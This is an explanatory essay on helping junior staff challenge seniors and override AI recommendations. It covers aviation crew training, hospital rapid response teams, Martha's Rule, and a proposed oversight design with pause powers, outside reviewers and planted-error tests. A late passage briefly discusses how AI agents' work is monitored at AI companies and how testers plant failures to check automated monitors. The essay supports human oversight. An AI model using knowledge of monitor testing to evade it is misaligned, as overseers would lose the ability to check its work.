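Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. Airlines developed it after accidents such as the crash of United Flight 173. According to *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, early courses borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots did not much like these courses. The training aimed to change attitudes, which were hard to measure and did not reliably affect what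 pilots did in the cockpit.

Airlines gradually moved to training behavior that an instructor can observe. Crews now practice it in full flight simulators, and instructors assess it alongside the crews' flying. In one routine, a pilot says what he is about to do, a colleague checks that it is right, and both watch the result. This probably makes it easier for a first officer to correct a captain, because checking is already part of the job.

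CRM also teaches pilots to expect errors, so that pointing one out carries less stigma. Junior crew members learn to volunteer information and give reasons, while staying open to persuasion. Captains learn to draw on what their colleagues know. The training therefore addresses Milanovich and colleagues' concern that captains may resent first officers who are taught to be blunter.

People generally like CRM courses, but that is weak evidence that the courses change their behavior. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts from aviation and found that training generally improved learning and behavior as well. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined the results of 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. By the usual convention,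 a large effect would put the average trained person ahead of about 79 percent of untrained people.

CRM covers briefings, workload and leadership as well as assertiveness, so a crew can improve its behavior score without the first officer contradicting the captain any more often. Crews in a simulator also know that an instructor is watching and that speaking up will earn credit, so they may speak up more there than on ordinary flights.

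*Does crew resource management training work?*, a 2006 review of 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power, found that trainees liked the courses but that the effects on learning and behavior were mixed. The reviewers could not establish whether the training had made anyone safer. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, called for more robust hospital studies that cover several centres and follow people over time.

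Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether crew resource management (CRM) training prevents them. Suppose an airline makes half a million flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights. Over ten years it would expect five accidents. If training halved the risk, it would expect two or three, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Accident rates across the whole industry have fallen since airlines introduced CRM, but aircraft and warning systems improved over the same period.

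Many airline pilots still hesitate to raise safety concerns, even though crew resource management (CRM) training has been standard for decades. Perkins and colleagues surveyed 822 pilots, and two-thirds said that as first officers they had hesitated to raise a concern between one and ten times a year. This could be a small share of flights, since a first officer may fly hundreds of times a year. The survey also did not compare these pilots with untrained ones, who might have hesitated much more.

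### Two challenges, then action

Graded assertiveness gives junior staff a sequence of increasingly direct things to say. One version, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A first officer whose captain is flying towards a storm might ask whether he has seen it on the radar, then say that their heading will take them into it. If the captain still doesn't change course, the first officer tells him to turn, and finally takes the controls. Someone who starts with a hint, as American first officers often did in Fischer and Orasanu's study, then knows what to say next.

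The two-challenge rule limits how long a concern can go unanswered. In aviation, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges takes control, which also protects the flight if a colleague has become incapacitated without anyone noticing. TeamSTEPPS, an American training programme for health care teams, has a milder version, in which staff should state a concern at least twice and, if nobody deals with it, take stronger action or go to a supervisor.

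The rule's wording affects when junior staff can act on it. On Air Florida Flight 90, the first officer questioned the engine readings more than twice, but the captain answered him, so a rule that counted only ignored challenges might not have applied. A rule that required a satisfactory answer would have given him more reason to act, but he would still have had to keep trusting his own reading of the instruments, which he soon began to doubt.

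Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues (2009) tested the rule with 40 trainee anaesthetists in *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*. In a simulated operation, colleagues gave the trainees reasons to object. Instructors then discussed the case with them, taught them the rule and showed them how to state a concern and ask about the other person's thinking. In a second simulation, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively, but their challenges to a nurse did not improve. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice in the first simulation.

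A randomised experiment by some of the same researchers found that a 50-minute workshop on speaking up made no significant difference to whether anaesthetists did so. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to either the workshop or a control group, then tested them with simulated problems caused by a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The result may not apply to trainees, but it suggests that knowing the technique isn't enough. The trainees in the other study had learned it while discussing their own silence in a case they had just been through, which may be a better way to teach it.

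### What leaders do

Junior staff also watch how their seniors react. Leader inclusiveness is what leaders say and do to invite other people's contributions and show appreciation for them. *Making It Safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units, which treat sick and premature newborns. People in higher-status professions generally felt more psychological safety. Doctors felt safer raising problems than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists.

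That gap was smaller in units where staff described the physician leaders as more inclusive. Units with more psychological safety were also more engaged in improving care. This suggests that a leader can reduce the effect of status on whether staff speak up without changing anyone's rank. But the survey cannot establish cause. Staff who already felt safe may have described their leaders more favorably, and confident nurses may have made it easier for doctors to be inclusive.

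One experiment suggests that encouragement from a senior surgeon makes trainees more likely to speak up. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. The surgeon then began to make a mistake in a simulated operation. Eighty-two percent of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30 percent of the discouraged students.

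A small change in the surgeon's manner made a very large difference. But no group had a surgeon who behaved neutrally, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. Medical students who have just met a surgeon also have little besides his manner to go on. A nurse who has worked with him for ten years will probably give more weight to how he reacted the last time someone challenged him.

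First officers likewise told Perkins and colleagues that captains had made them feel undervalued, micromanaged or demeaned. Captains who asked for feedback, used inclusive language and admitted that they could be wrong made it easier to speak up. A captain can do this in a minute before takeoff, but the first officer's willingness to object then depends on who the captain is.

### Calling for help without asking the doctor

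Rapid response teams make ward nurses less dependent on a patient's own doctors, whom they traditionally had to persuade to come. A nurse worried about a patient can phone critical care staff herself if the patient meets set criteria, such as a very fast pulse. Many hospitals also accept worry alone as a reason to call.

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce these teams. Those hospitals had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care was similar, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and 5.9 in the others.

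Staff in the hospitals with the new teams were allowed to call them, but did so for only about 30 percent of the patients who had met the criteria before an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Some nurses may not have taken the measurements that would have revealed the problem, and others may have preferred to phone the patient's usual doctor. Permission to call does not address either of these reasons.

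Later research is more favourable. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) combined 29 studies and found about 13 percent lower hospital mortality among adults and about a third fewer cardiac arrests. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced a rapid response team, and hospital care was improving in other ways too. The teams also bring skilled staff to the bedside sooner, so nurses' greater freedom to object is not the only explanation for any lives saved.

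### Martha's Rule

England has extended this kind of direct route to patients and their families. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, anyone worried about a deteriorating patient can phone for a rapid review by a different team if the patient's own team is not responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.

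Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* gives outcomes for the 16,160 calls up to May 2026. Of these, 4,986 concerned acute deterioration, and 2,965 of those led to a change in treatment. The changes included 664 transfers, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward. Thousands of other calls led staff to deal with problems such as delayed tests or medicines.

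Families made most of the calls. The breakdown by caller in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) runs to March.

| Caller | Calls | Share concerning acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration. Staff may be better at recognising it, and families also phone about poor communication. But staff may also wait until they are nearly certain before bypassing a colleague, and some useful concerns may therefore never reach the helpline. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 156 staff calls, less than one per site. Perhaps staff seldom needed the helpline because their usual ways of raising concerns worked. Some hospitals had also introduced it only on certain wards.

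Martha's parents see staff calls to the helplines as evidence of "hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to being challenged", according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). The calls suggest that trained staff sometimes cannot get a response from the team in charge, but it is unclear how often rank was the reason, since a team may also fail to respond because it is short-staffed.

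Nobody yet knows how many lives the rule has saved, because the figures have no comparison group and some patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call. An early evaluation at three hospital trusts found that patients, families and staff felt the rule helped them be heard. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* describes a larger study, funded by England's public health research body, that will examine intensive care admissions and deaths across all the acute hospitals using the rule.

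The rule still depends on "someone being able to speak up", as the patient safety charity AvMA points out in *Martha's Rule and building a joined-up approach to patient safety*. In a 2025 survey, 32 percent of the public had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. A pilot in seven trusts' emergency departments produced only 69 calls in about six months, although some led to urgent surgery or intensive care. The NHS plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments by March 2028.

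### Authority to stop work

Many companies in hazardous industries tell every worker, including contractors, that they may stop a job they think is unsafe. On paper, this gives workers more power than any of the other measures, because their decision takes effect at once without anyone else's agreement.

Workers often do not use their authority to stop work. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) studied what helps and hinders them, and the title of their paper quotes one reason: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." A company can give workers this authority without changing its deadlines. In the earlier formula, the rule may lower *O*, the penalty for stopping a job that turns out to be safe, but it does not change *c*, the burden of stopping at all. A worker may have to explain the delay to a supervisor and face colleagues who wanted to finish and go home. If she works for a contractor,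 she may also worry that the client won't hire her firm again.

Toyota's assembly lines show how a company can reduce that burden. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader for help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the workstation, and stops only if they haven't solved the problem by then. Most pulls therefore cause little lost production, and the worker can ask for help without being sure that anything is wrong. A drilling crew or a surgical team can't always work this way, because some jobs are dangerous to leave half done.

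### When the disagreement is with software

None of these studies tested whether the intervention helps junior staff overrule an AI recommendation, so how well each intervention would work for that purpose is largely inference.

Assertiveness training should help most when a person is defending the recommendation. Adam Hart had to persuade a charge nurse, and a rule telling him to object twice and then call a physician would have suited his situation well. The same rule would not help a nurse alone with a pop-up message, because objecting more firmly does not change what the software recommends. She first has to notice the error, and Skitka's experiment suggests that training only partly helps with that.

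Crew resource management (CRM) already covers some work with automation, since pilots use its routine of announcing, checking and monitoring when they change an autopilot's settings. Shively and colleagues propose treating automation as a member of the crew, which would explain its suggestions and assess alternatives that the pilot puts forward. A first officer who doubted a suggestion could then dispute its reasoning or propose another option. But they report no test of the idea, and they discuss assertiveness in terms of how software could get a pilot's attention, not how a junior pilot could reject its advice.

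Leader inclusiveness could also work well with AI recommendations where staff see the software as management's choice. If a senior doctor tells nurses that the sepsis model is sometimes wrong and thanks one who catches an error, disagreeing with an alert no longer looks like disagreeing with her. Her encouragement would mean less if the hospital still marked nurses down for overrides, as Pa Vue says Kaiser does.

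Authority to stop work carries over best to settings where waiting is safe. A benefits clerk could delay a doubtful decision to cut off someone's payments until a colleague has reviewed it. A pilot who gets a collision avoidance command has no time to consult a colleague, and pausing sepsis treatment can harm the patient.

Martha's Rule offers the most relevant evidence, because callers often disagreed with what a score implied. Between June 2025 and May 2026, 82 percent of the calls about acute deterioration concerned patients whose early warning score would not have triggered a review. Of these calls, 14 percent led to a transfer and 55 percent to another change in treatment. The score did not necessarily miss 82 percent of deteriorating patients, since a high score normally brings a review without a call to the helpline. NHS England advises caution with these figures, but they show that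 a concern can lead to treatment despite a reassuring score, if the caller can reach people who will examine the patient.

The same route would be less useful if the second team relied on the score too. It also helps only when staff think a patient may need more care, because that is the purpose of rapid response teams and Martha's Rule. Melissa Beebe thought her patient needed less, and a nurse can't reasonably call an emergency team to prevent an unnecessary blood test.

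## Designing oversight for staff with little authority

Melissa Beebe needed someone who could look at her patient and quickly confirm that the blood test was unnecessary. A legal right to overrule the alert might have protected her job, but she could still have been wrong about the patient. Oversight by junior staff works only if their good objections take effect and someone catches most of the mistaken ones.

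### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. It doesn't count powers that make no real difference, which it calls "pseudo-options". Its examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. A nurse who can type her disagreement into a field that nobody reads also has only a pseudo-option.

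By their definition, someone who can't change the outcome is not morally responsible for it either.

Newer work pays more attention to the workplace. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of "fictional human oversight", in which an organisation only appears to keep humans in control. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgment. Protection is an important addition for junior staff. A nurse may know an alert is wrong, want to stop it and have permission to do so, but keep quiet because her manager will write her next appraisal.

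Researchers derived these lists mostly by reasoning from earlier studies. The lists don't specify how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues left that vague on purpose because different jobs need different amounts. When an overseer meets the conditions, her mistakes also have more effect, so an employer has to consider how often her doubts are right.

### How much authority pays

Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are wrong. Staff doubt 60 of the wrong alerts and 45 of the right ones. They feel entitled to act on half of their doubts, the rules permit them to act on 60 percent of those, and colleagues heed 80 percent of the resulting objections. Multiplying the three rates shows that 24 percent of doubts take effect, so staff overrule about 14 wrong alerts and about 11 right ones.

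Now suppose the hospital raises the three rates to 80, 95 and 90 percent, so that 68 percent of doubts take effect. The last three rows of the table give the net benefit, counting each corrected error as one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts corrected | 14 | 41 |
| Right alerts overruled | 11 | 31 |
| Net benefit if a wrong override costs half as much as an uncorrected error | 9 | 26 |
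| Net benefit if it costs the same | 4 | 10 |
| Net benefit if it costs twice as much | −7 | −21 |

These numbers are invented, but giving staff more authority generally leads them to act on more of their doubts, both right and wrong. In this example, more authority helps only if a wrong override does less than 60/45, or about 1.33, times as much harm as an uncorrected error. If the alerts concern a treatable emergency and a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary test, giving nurses more power to dismiss alerts would do harm.

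The calculation also assumes that the doubts people now keep to themselves are as likely to be right as the ones they act on, but they may be less so. Suppose the 25 doubts that take effect today are the ones staff feel surest about, and 20 of them are right. The change would then add 21 corrections and 26 wrong overrides, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong override did less than about 0.8 times as much harm as an uncorrected error.

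The same authority is much safer if an objection only puts an alert on hold until another clinician has promptly examined the patient. With the higher rates of entitlement and permission, staff would hold about 46 wrong alerts and 34 right ones. If the clinician upholds 90 percent of the sound objections and 30 percent of the mistaken ones, the hospital still corrects 41 errors but overrules only ten good alerts. The other 24 good alerts take effect a little late. Leaving aside any harm from that delay, the arrangement now does more good than harm as long as a wrong override is less than four times as harmful as an uncorrected error.

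### Six steps and the evidence for them

These numbers are a reason to let junior staff pause a recommendation while someone else settles the matter quickly. The table sets out six steps for doing this. Nobody has tested them together, and most of the evidence comes from settings without AI.

| Step | Closest evidence | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Find who sees the relevant facts first | Allegheny's call screeners could hear the caller and read the family's records, and they caught many faulty scores | Tracing past errors will identify the right overseer |
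| Let that person pause or take the safer action alone | In a randomised trial, hospitals that introduced teams nurses could call directly had nearly three times as many emergency calls | Staff will use a similar power against software, and patients will benefit |
| Send disputes to an outside reviewer with a time limit | Calls under Martha's Rule often led to a change in treatment, but there was no comparison group | The time limit will help, and outside reviewers will settle disputes about AI well |
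| Oblige the reviewer to answer | In cockpit recordings, crews spoke up slightly less when colleagues listened poorly | A duty to answer will make staff more willing to object |
| Use override records to judge the system and keep them out of routine appraisal | Freelancers made more mistakes when an evaluator could see how often they followed an AI | The same is true of employees, and the records will reveal faults in the system |
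| Test with planted errors and report results by rank | Airports plant errors in routine work | Such tests will work for staff who need other people's cooperation to correct an error |

### Finding who sees the facts first

An organisation can review its recent errors and ask who first had the fact that contradicted each recommendation, and when. In two cases, that person was not in charge. In Henderson, Adam Hart saw the dialysis catheter. In the county where Kuo and colleagues studied the housing score, an outreach worker knew that a client had stopped going to the emergency room and moved into a tent.

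This takes some staff time, and the answer may embarrass managers who had named themselves as the overseers. The method also covers only errors that somebody has already discovered. If the software regularly misses a kind of patient whom nobody follows up, no past case will show who could have noticed.

The relevant facts may also be split between people, such as a night nurse who saw the patient and a pharmacist who knew about the drugs. Naming both as overseers can make things worse, because each may leave it to the other to object. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they applied their planning template to a hiring system with two designated overseers. One person should have the duty to object, and the other should have an easy way to pass on what they know.

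Sometimes the exercise shows that nobody on the front line can see the relevant facts. A benefits clerk whose screen shows only a name and a score has nothing to compare the score with. Her employer has to give her the file and time to read it, or stop relying on her to catch errors.

### A power to pause

The person who sees the problem should be able to pause the recommendation, or take the safer action, without asking anyone. Managers and senior professionals have to decide in advance which action is safer for each type of recommendation. For a dialysis patient, the safer action may be to hold the fluids for a few minutes while a doctor comes. For a suspected infection, drawing the blood is probably safer, so Beebe might still have had to do the test unless a doctor could answer almost immediately. A benefits clerk would keep the payments going.

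*A nursing perspective on human-AI collaboration in personalized breast cancer care pathways* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests varying authority by stage of care. During long-term follow-up, a nurse would interpret the system's alerts and a physician would review those the nurse escalated. In palliative care, staff could override the system at any time. The proposal is untested, but it is more practical than a single rule for a whole hospital because the harm from a mistaken override differs so much between stages.

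The main drawback is that correct recommendations are delayed. In the example, staff put 34 correct alerts on hold per 1,000 alerts. The total delay is about eight and a half hours if each hold lasts 15 minutes, and 136 hours if each lasts four hours. Some sepsis patients could die during a four-hour hold, so a hospital that can't provide a quick second look should not offer a long pause for urgent treatment.

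The option to pause can easily be useless in practice. If Hart had put the fluids on hold and the charge nurse had asked another nurse to start them, his power would have meant very little. The hold therefore has to apply to the recommendation itself and bind everyone until the reviewer lifts it. Workers with authority to stop a dangerous job often don't use it because stopping is so much trouble, so pausing should take one click and no form. Staff could also pause too often, since a tired nurse might hold an alert near the end of a shift to leave the work to someone else.

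### A reviewer who has to answer

The reviewer should be outside the overseer's chain of command, because the overseer may be questioning her own manager's instruction. A ward nurse's reviewer could be a critical care doctor or senior nurse from another team, and a benefits clerk's could be an appeals officer in a different office.

A reviewer outside the line of command may still have a stake in the decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that an overseer should not benefit when the AI's output is approved. The same should apply to reviewers. An insurer's doctor may never have met the coordinator who objects to a discharge date, but if his bonus depends on short stays, he has a reason to reject her objection.

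Zhang and colleagues would make escalation mandatory in three situations: when the AI has low confidence, when staff use it outside the conditions in which it was validated, and when a clinician disagrees with it and a mistake could be very harmful. Software could detect low confidence and some unvalidated uses without anyone having to object, so a nurse would not have to start an argument to get those cases reviewed.

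They suggest that a multidisciplinary team or a digital governance lead could do the reviewing. A team that meets weekly can't help a nurse who has to decide now whether to give saline, so the time limit partly determines who can be the reviewer. For urgent care, the reviewer has to be someone on call who can examine the patient.

The reviewer may also just repeat the score. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, and a reviewer could do the same by looking at the patient or the file first. This takes longer than agreeing with the score. In the example, staff would send about 80 disputes per 1,000 alerts, which would take about 13 hours of skilled time to review at ten minutes each. The hospital would correct 27 more errors than under the original arrangement, with about half an hour of review for each. That seems worthwhile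 if the errors are dangerous, but a small hospital may have nobody to do the reviews at night.

The rules must also specify what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. If the original recommendation takes effect again, a reviewer can defeat an objection by ignoring it, but if the hold continues, a correct alert may stay blocked. A second reviewer on call would reduce both risks but cost more. If neither reviewer is available, the action chosen in advance as safer should take effect.

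Finally, the reviewer should have to tell the objector what they decided and why. Staff in the county that Kuo and colleagues studied were used to something similar, since they could discuss changes to the old housing questionnaire at least once a year. The county held some information sessions before it introduced the algorithm, but afterwards, one worker said, "I didn't hear anything about follow up". County workers reported considerable doubt within the county that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about the system. Yet the workers and homeless people interviewed for the study pointed out specific weaknesses, such as the missing records of people who use free clinics.

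People who are required to answer objections may send stock replies. "Reviewed, no change" technically answers a nurse but gives her no reason to object next time. Someone would have to check that a sample of the replies address the objections.

The reviewer should do most of the writing. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may not override a system if they have to file a report afterwards and fear that they have no good explanation. But Zhang and colleagues want clinicians to document every override, including the AI's output, their reasons, the patient's preferences and the final action. A hospital could collect most of this information without discouraging nurses from overriding the AI. The software can record its own output and the final action, the nurse can give her reason in a sentence, and the reviewer can write the rest.

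### What override records are for

Staff objections to an AI system's recommendations are evidence about the software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for companies preparing to comply with the EU AI Act, including whether human evaluations that differ from the system's outputs are used to update it. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, the person who handles individual cases can report a problem to developers, who can retrain the system, or to compliance staff, who can enforce the rules.

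In the example, staff doubt 60 percent of wrong alerts and 5 percent of right ones, which gives 105 doubts per 1,000 alerts. If a data fault doubled the number of wrong alerts from 100 to 200, staff would doubt 120 of those and 40 of the 800 right ones. The total would rise to 160, and someone tracking it could look for a fault before anyone had proved an alert wrong. If most of the new doubts concerned dialysis patients, the developers would also know where to look.

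Under the original arrangement, only 25 of the 105 doubts took effect, so a log of successful overrides would miss most of them. The software should therefore let people record a doubt even when they follow the recommendation. This requires one more button and takes a few seconds.

The number of doubts can still mislead, because it may rise when new staff join or when people tire of alerts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a fall in disagreement over time could mean growing acquiescence rather than a better system. To tell these explanations apart, someone skilled and independent has to check a random sample of alerts, including some that nobody doubted. Otherwise the organisation knows only how often people disagree with the software.

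Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to evaluate performance. A nurse who expects that will object less often, or only when she is certain, so the records will be less informative about the software. The safety team should therefore hold the records, and line managers should not use them in routine appraisals.

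A manager who sees only anonymous totals may take longer to notice an employee who overrules the system badly. This matters less if the manager would only have counted each person's overrides, since the better and worse bail judges overrode their algorithm about equally often. The safety team can privately show employees how their own overrides turned out, to help them learn. If a patient is harmed, the hospital can investigate the care in the usual way. On a ward with only four night nurses, however, a manager could probably work out who had made the overrides in an anonymous total, so the safety team would have to combine results from several wards.

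### Planted errors

Real errors may be rare, so an organisation that wants to know whether its overseers catch them has to plant some. Many airports already do this with X-ray machines that sometimes add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and record whether the security officer spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88 percent of these pictures. The pictures also give officers frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

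Rare errors are harder to catch. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when half did. People overseeing software that is nearly always right probably have the same difficulty.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives another precedent. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies, although outside testers have planted failures to test the companies' automated monitors.

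*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether overseers detect problems, intervene when necessary and override accurately. A test with planted errors can reveal that only physicians press the pause button, which a checklist would miss if it only confirmed that the button exists.

For junior staff, the test has to track what happens after someone notices the error. An airport can record whether an officer spotted the gun, but a nurse may notice a wrong dose and say nothing, or speak up and fail to persuade anyone. In the original example, staff noticed 60 of the 100 errors, felt entitled to act on 30, had permission to act on 18 and persuaded colleagues on 14. Training them to be more sceptical might help with the 40 errors they missed, but it would do nothing about the 46 that they noticed but that still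 got through.

A hospital can see where to intervene if it reports, by rank, how many AI errors staff notice, how many they raise, and how many are then acted on. If nurses notice as many errors as doctors but raise half as many, the problem is that nurses feel less entitled to object. If nurses raise errors and nothing happens, the hospital should look at their permissions and at how senior staff respond. Letting staff press a button to record a doubt when it arises is more reliable than asking them later what they remember.

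Small tests can't reliably detect small differences between groups. If two groups each face 100 planted errors and catch around 60 percent, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also stress counting false alarms, since someone who rejects everything would seem to detect every error. In one of their examples with 100 planted errors, raising the number of correct cases from 100 to 400 cuts the uncertainty in a combined measure of hits and false alarms by about a third. A small clinic would have to pool its results with other clinics or run the test for a long time.

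People may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the airport's test images. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34 percent looked unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay in plain view on top of a purse. The share was 65 percent for images with loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those with a bag. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate how well people detect real problems, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

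Unlike a fake bag image, a planted drug dose could kill a patient. Hospitals would have to use simulated patients or have someone ready to intercept the error, and both are expensive. Planted alerts in live work also take time away from real patients.

A nurse's final score depends partly on whether the charge nurse listens, so it would be unfair for a hospital to discipline her for uncorrected errors. Airport officers' scores depend largely on their own eyesight and attention, so it is reasonable that EU rules require those who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The hospital could do that when a nurse fails to notice an error, and report results for the later stages only for whole ranks and units.

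### When the front line is the wrong place to check

Some systems will fail these tests however well the organisation treats its staff, most clearly when staff can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 alerts are wrong and staff doubt 10 percent of both the right and the wrong ones, they will doubt 90 right alerts and ten wrong ones. Overriding all of these helps only if a wrong override does less than a ninth of the harm of an uncorrected error. Giving such staff more authority would usually make decisions worse.

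In other cases there is no time to pause, as with a collision warning in an aircraft, or there is too much to review. According to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. Making those reviewers feel more entitled to object would not affect the records they don't review.

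Staff who can currently catch errors may also lose that ability. In a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Gan and Gan also simulated organisations that decide how much unaided practice to pay for. The organisation with the best automated checker caught 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, but it kept up no routine practice and caught only 21.5 percent when the checker first failed. The organisation with the weakest checker caught 86.8 percent while the checker worked and 75 percent when it first failed.

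These results come from a model, and the gap shrank to six points after ten periods of retraining. Even so, a hospital that expects nurses to take over from its software should make them practise without it. American nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume.

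Where staff can't provide the check, Gan and Gan suggest delaying the decision, suspending the service or getting independent expertise before the next important decision. An organisation could also restrict what the system does. A benefits agency might let its software approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a team with the full file and time to phone the claimant. A hospital might switch off an alert for dialysis patients until someone had tested it on them. Some errors are easier to catch before they reach frontline staff. An automatic check for missing data might have found the false zeros in Allegheny County before any screener saw a faulty score.

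These alternatives have drawbacks too. The agency would pay for more caseworkers, some dialysis patients with sepsis would get no alert, and a central team would know less about each patient than the nurse at the bedside. Gaube and colleagues leave open what an organisation should do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable. It would help to decide before the system goes live how many planted errors staff must correct, and who will switch it off if they correct fewer. Otherwise the organisation may keep the system running and leave a nurse responsible for errors she could not have stopped.
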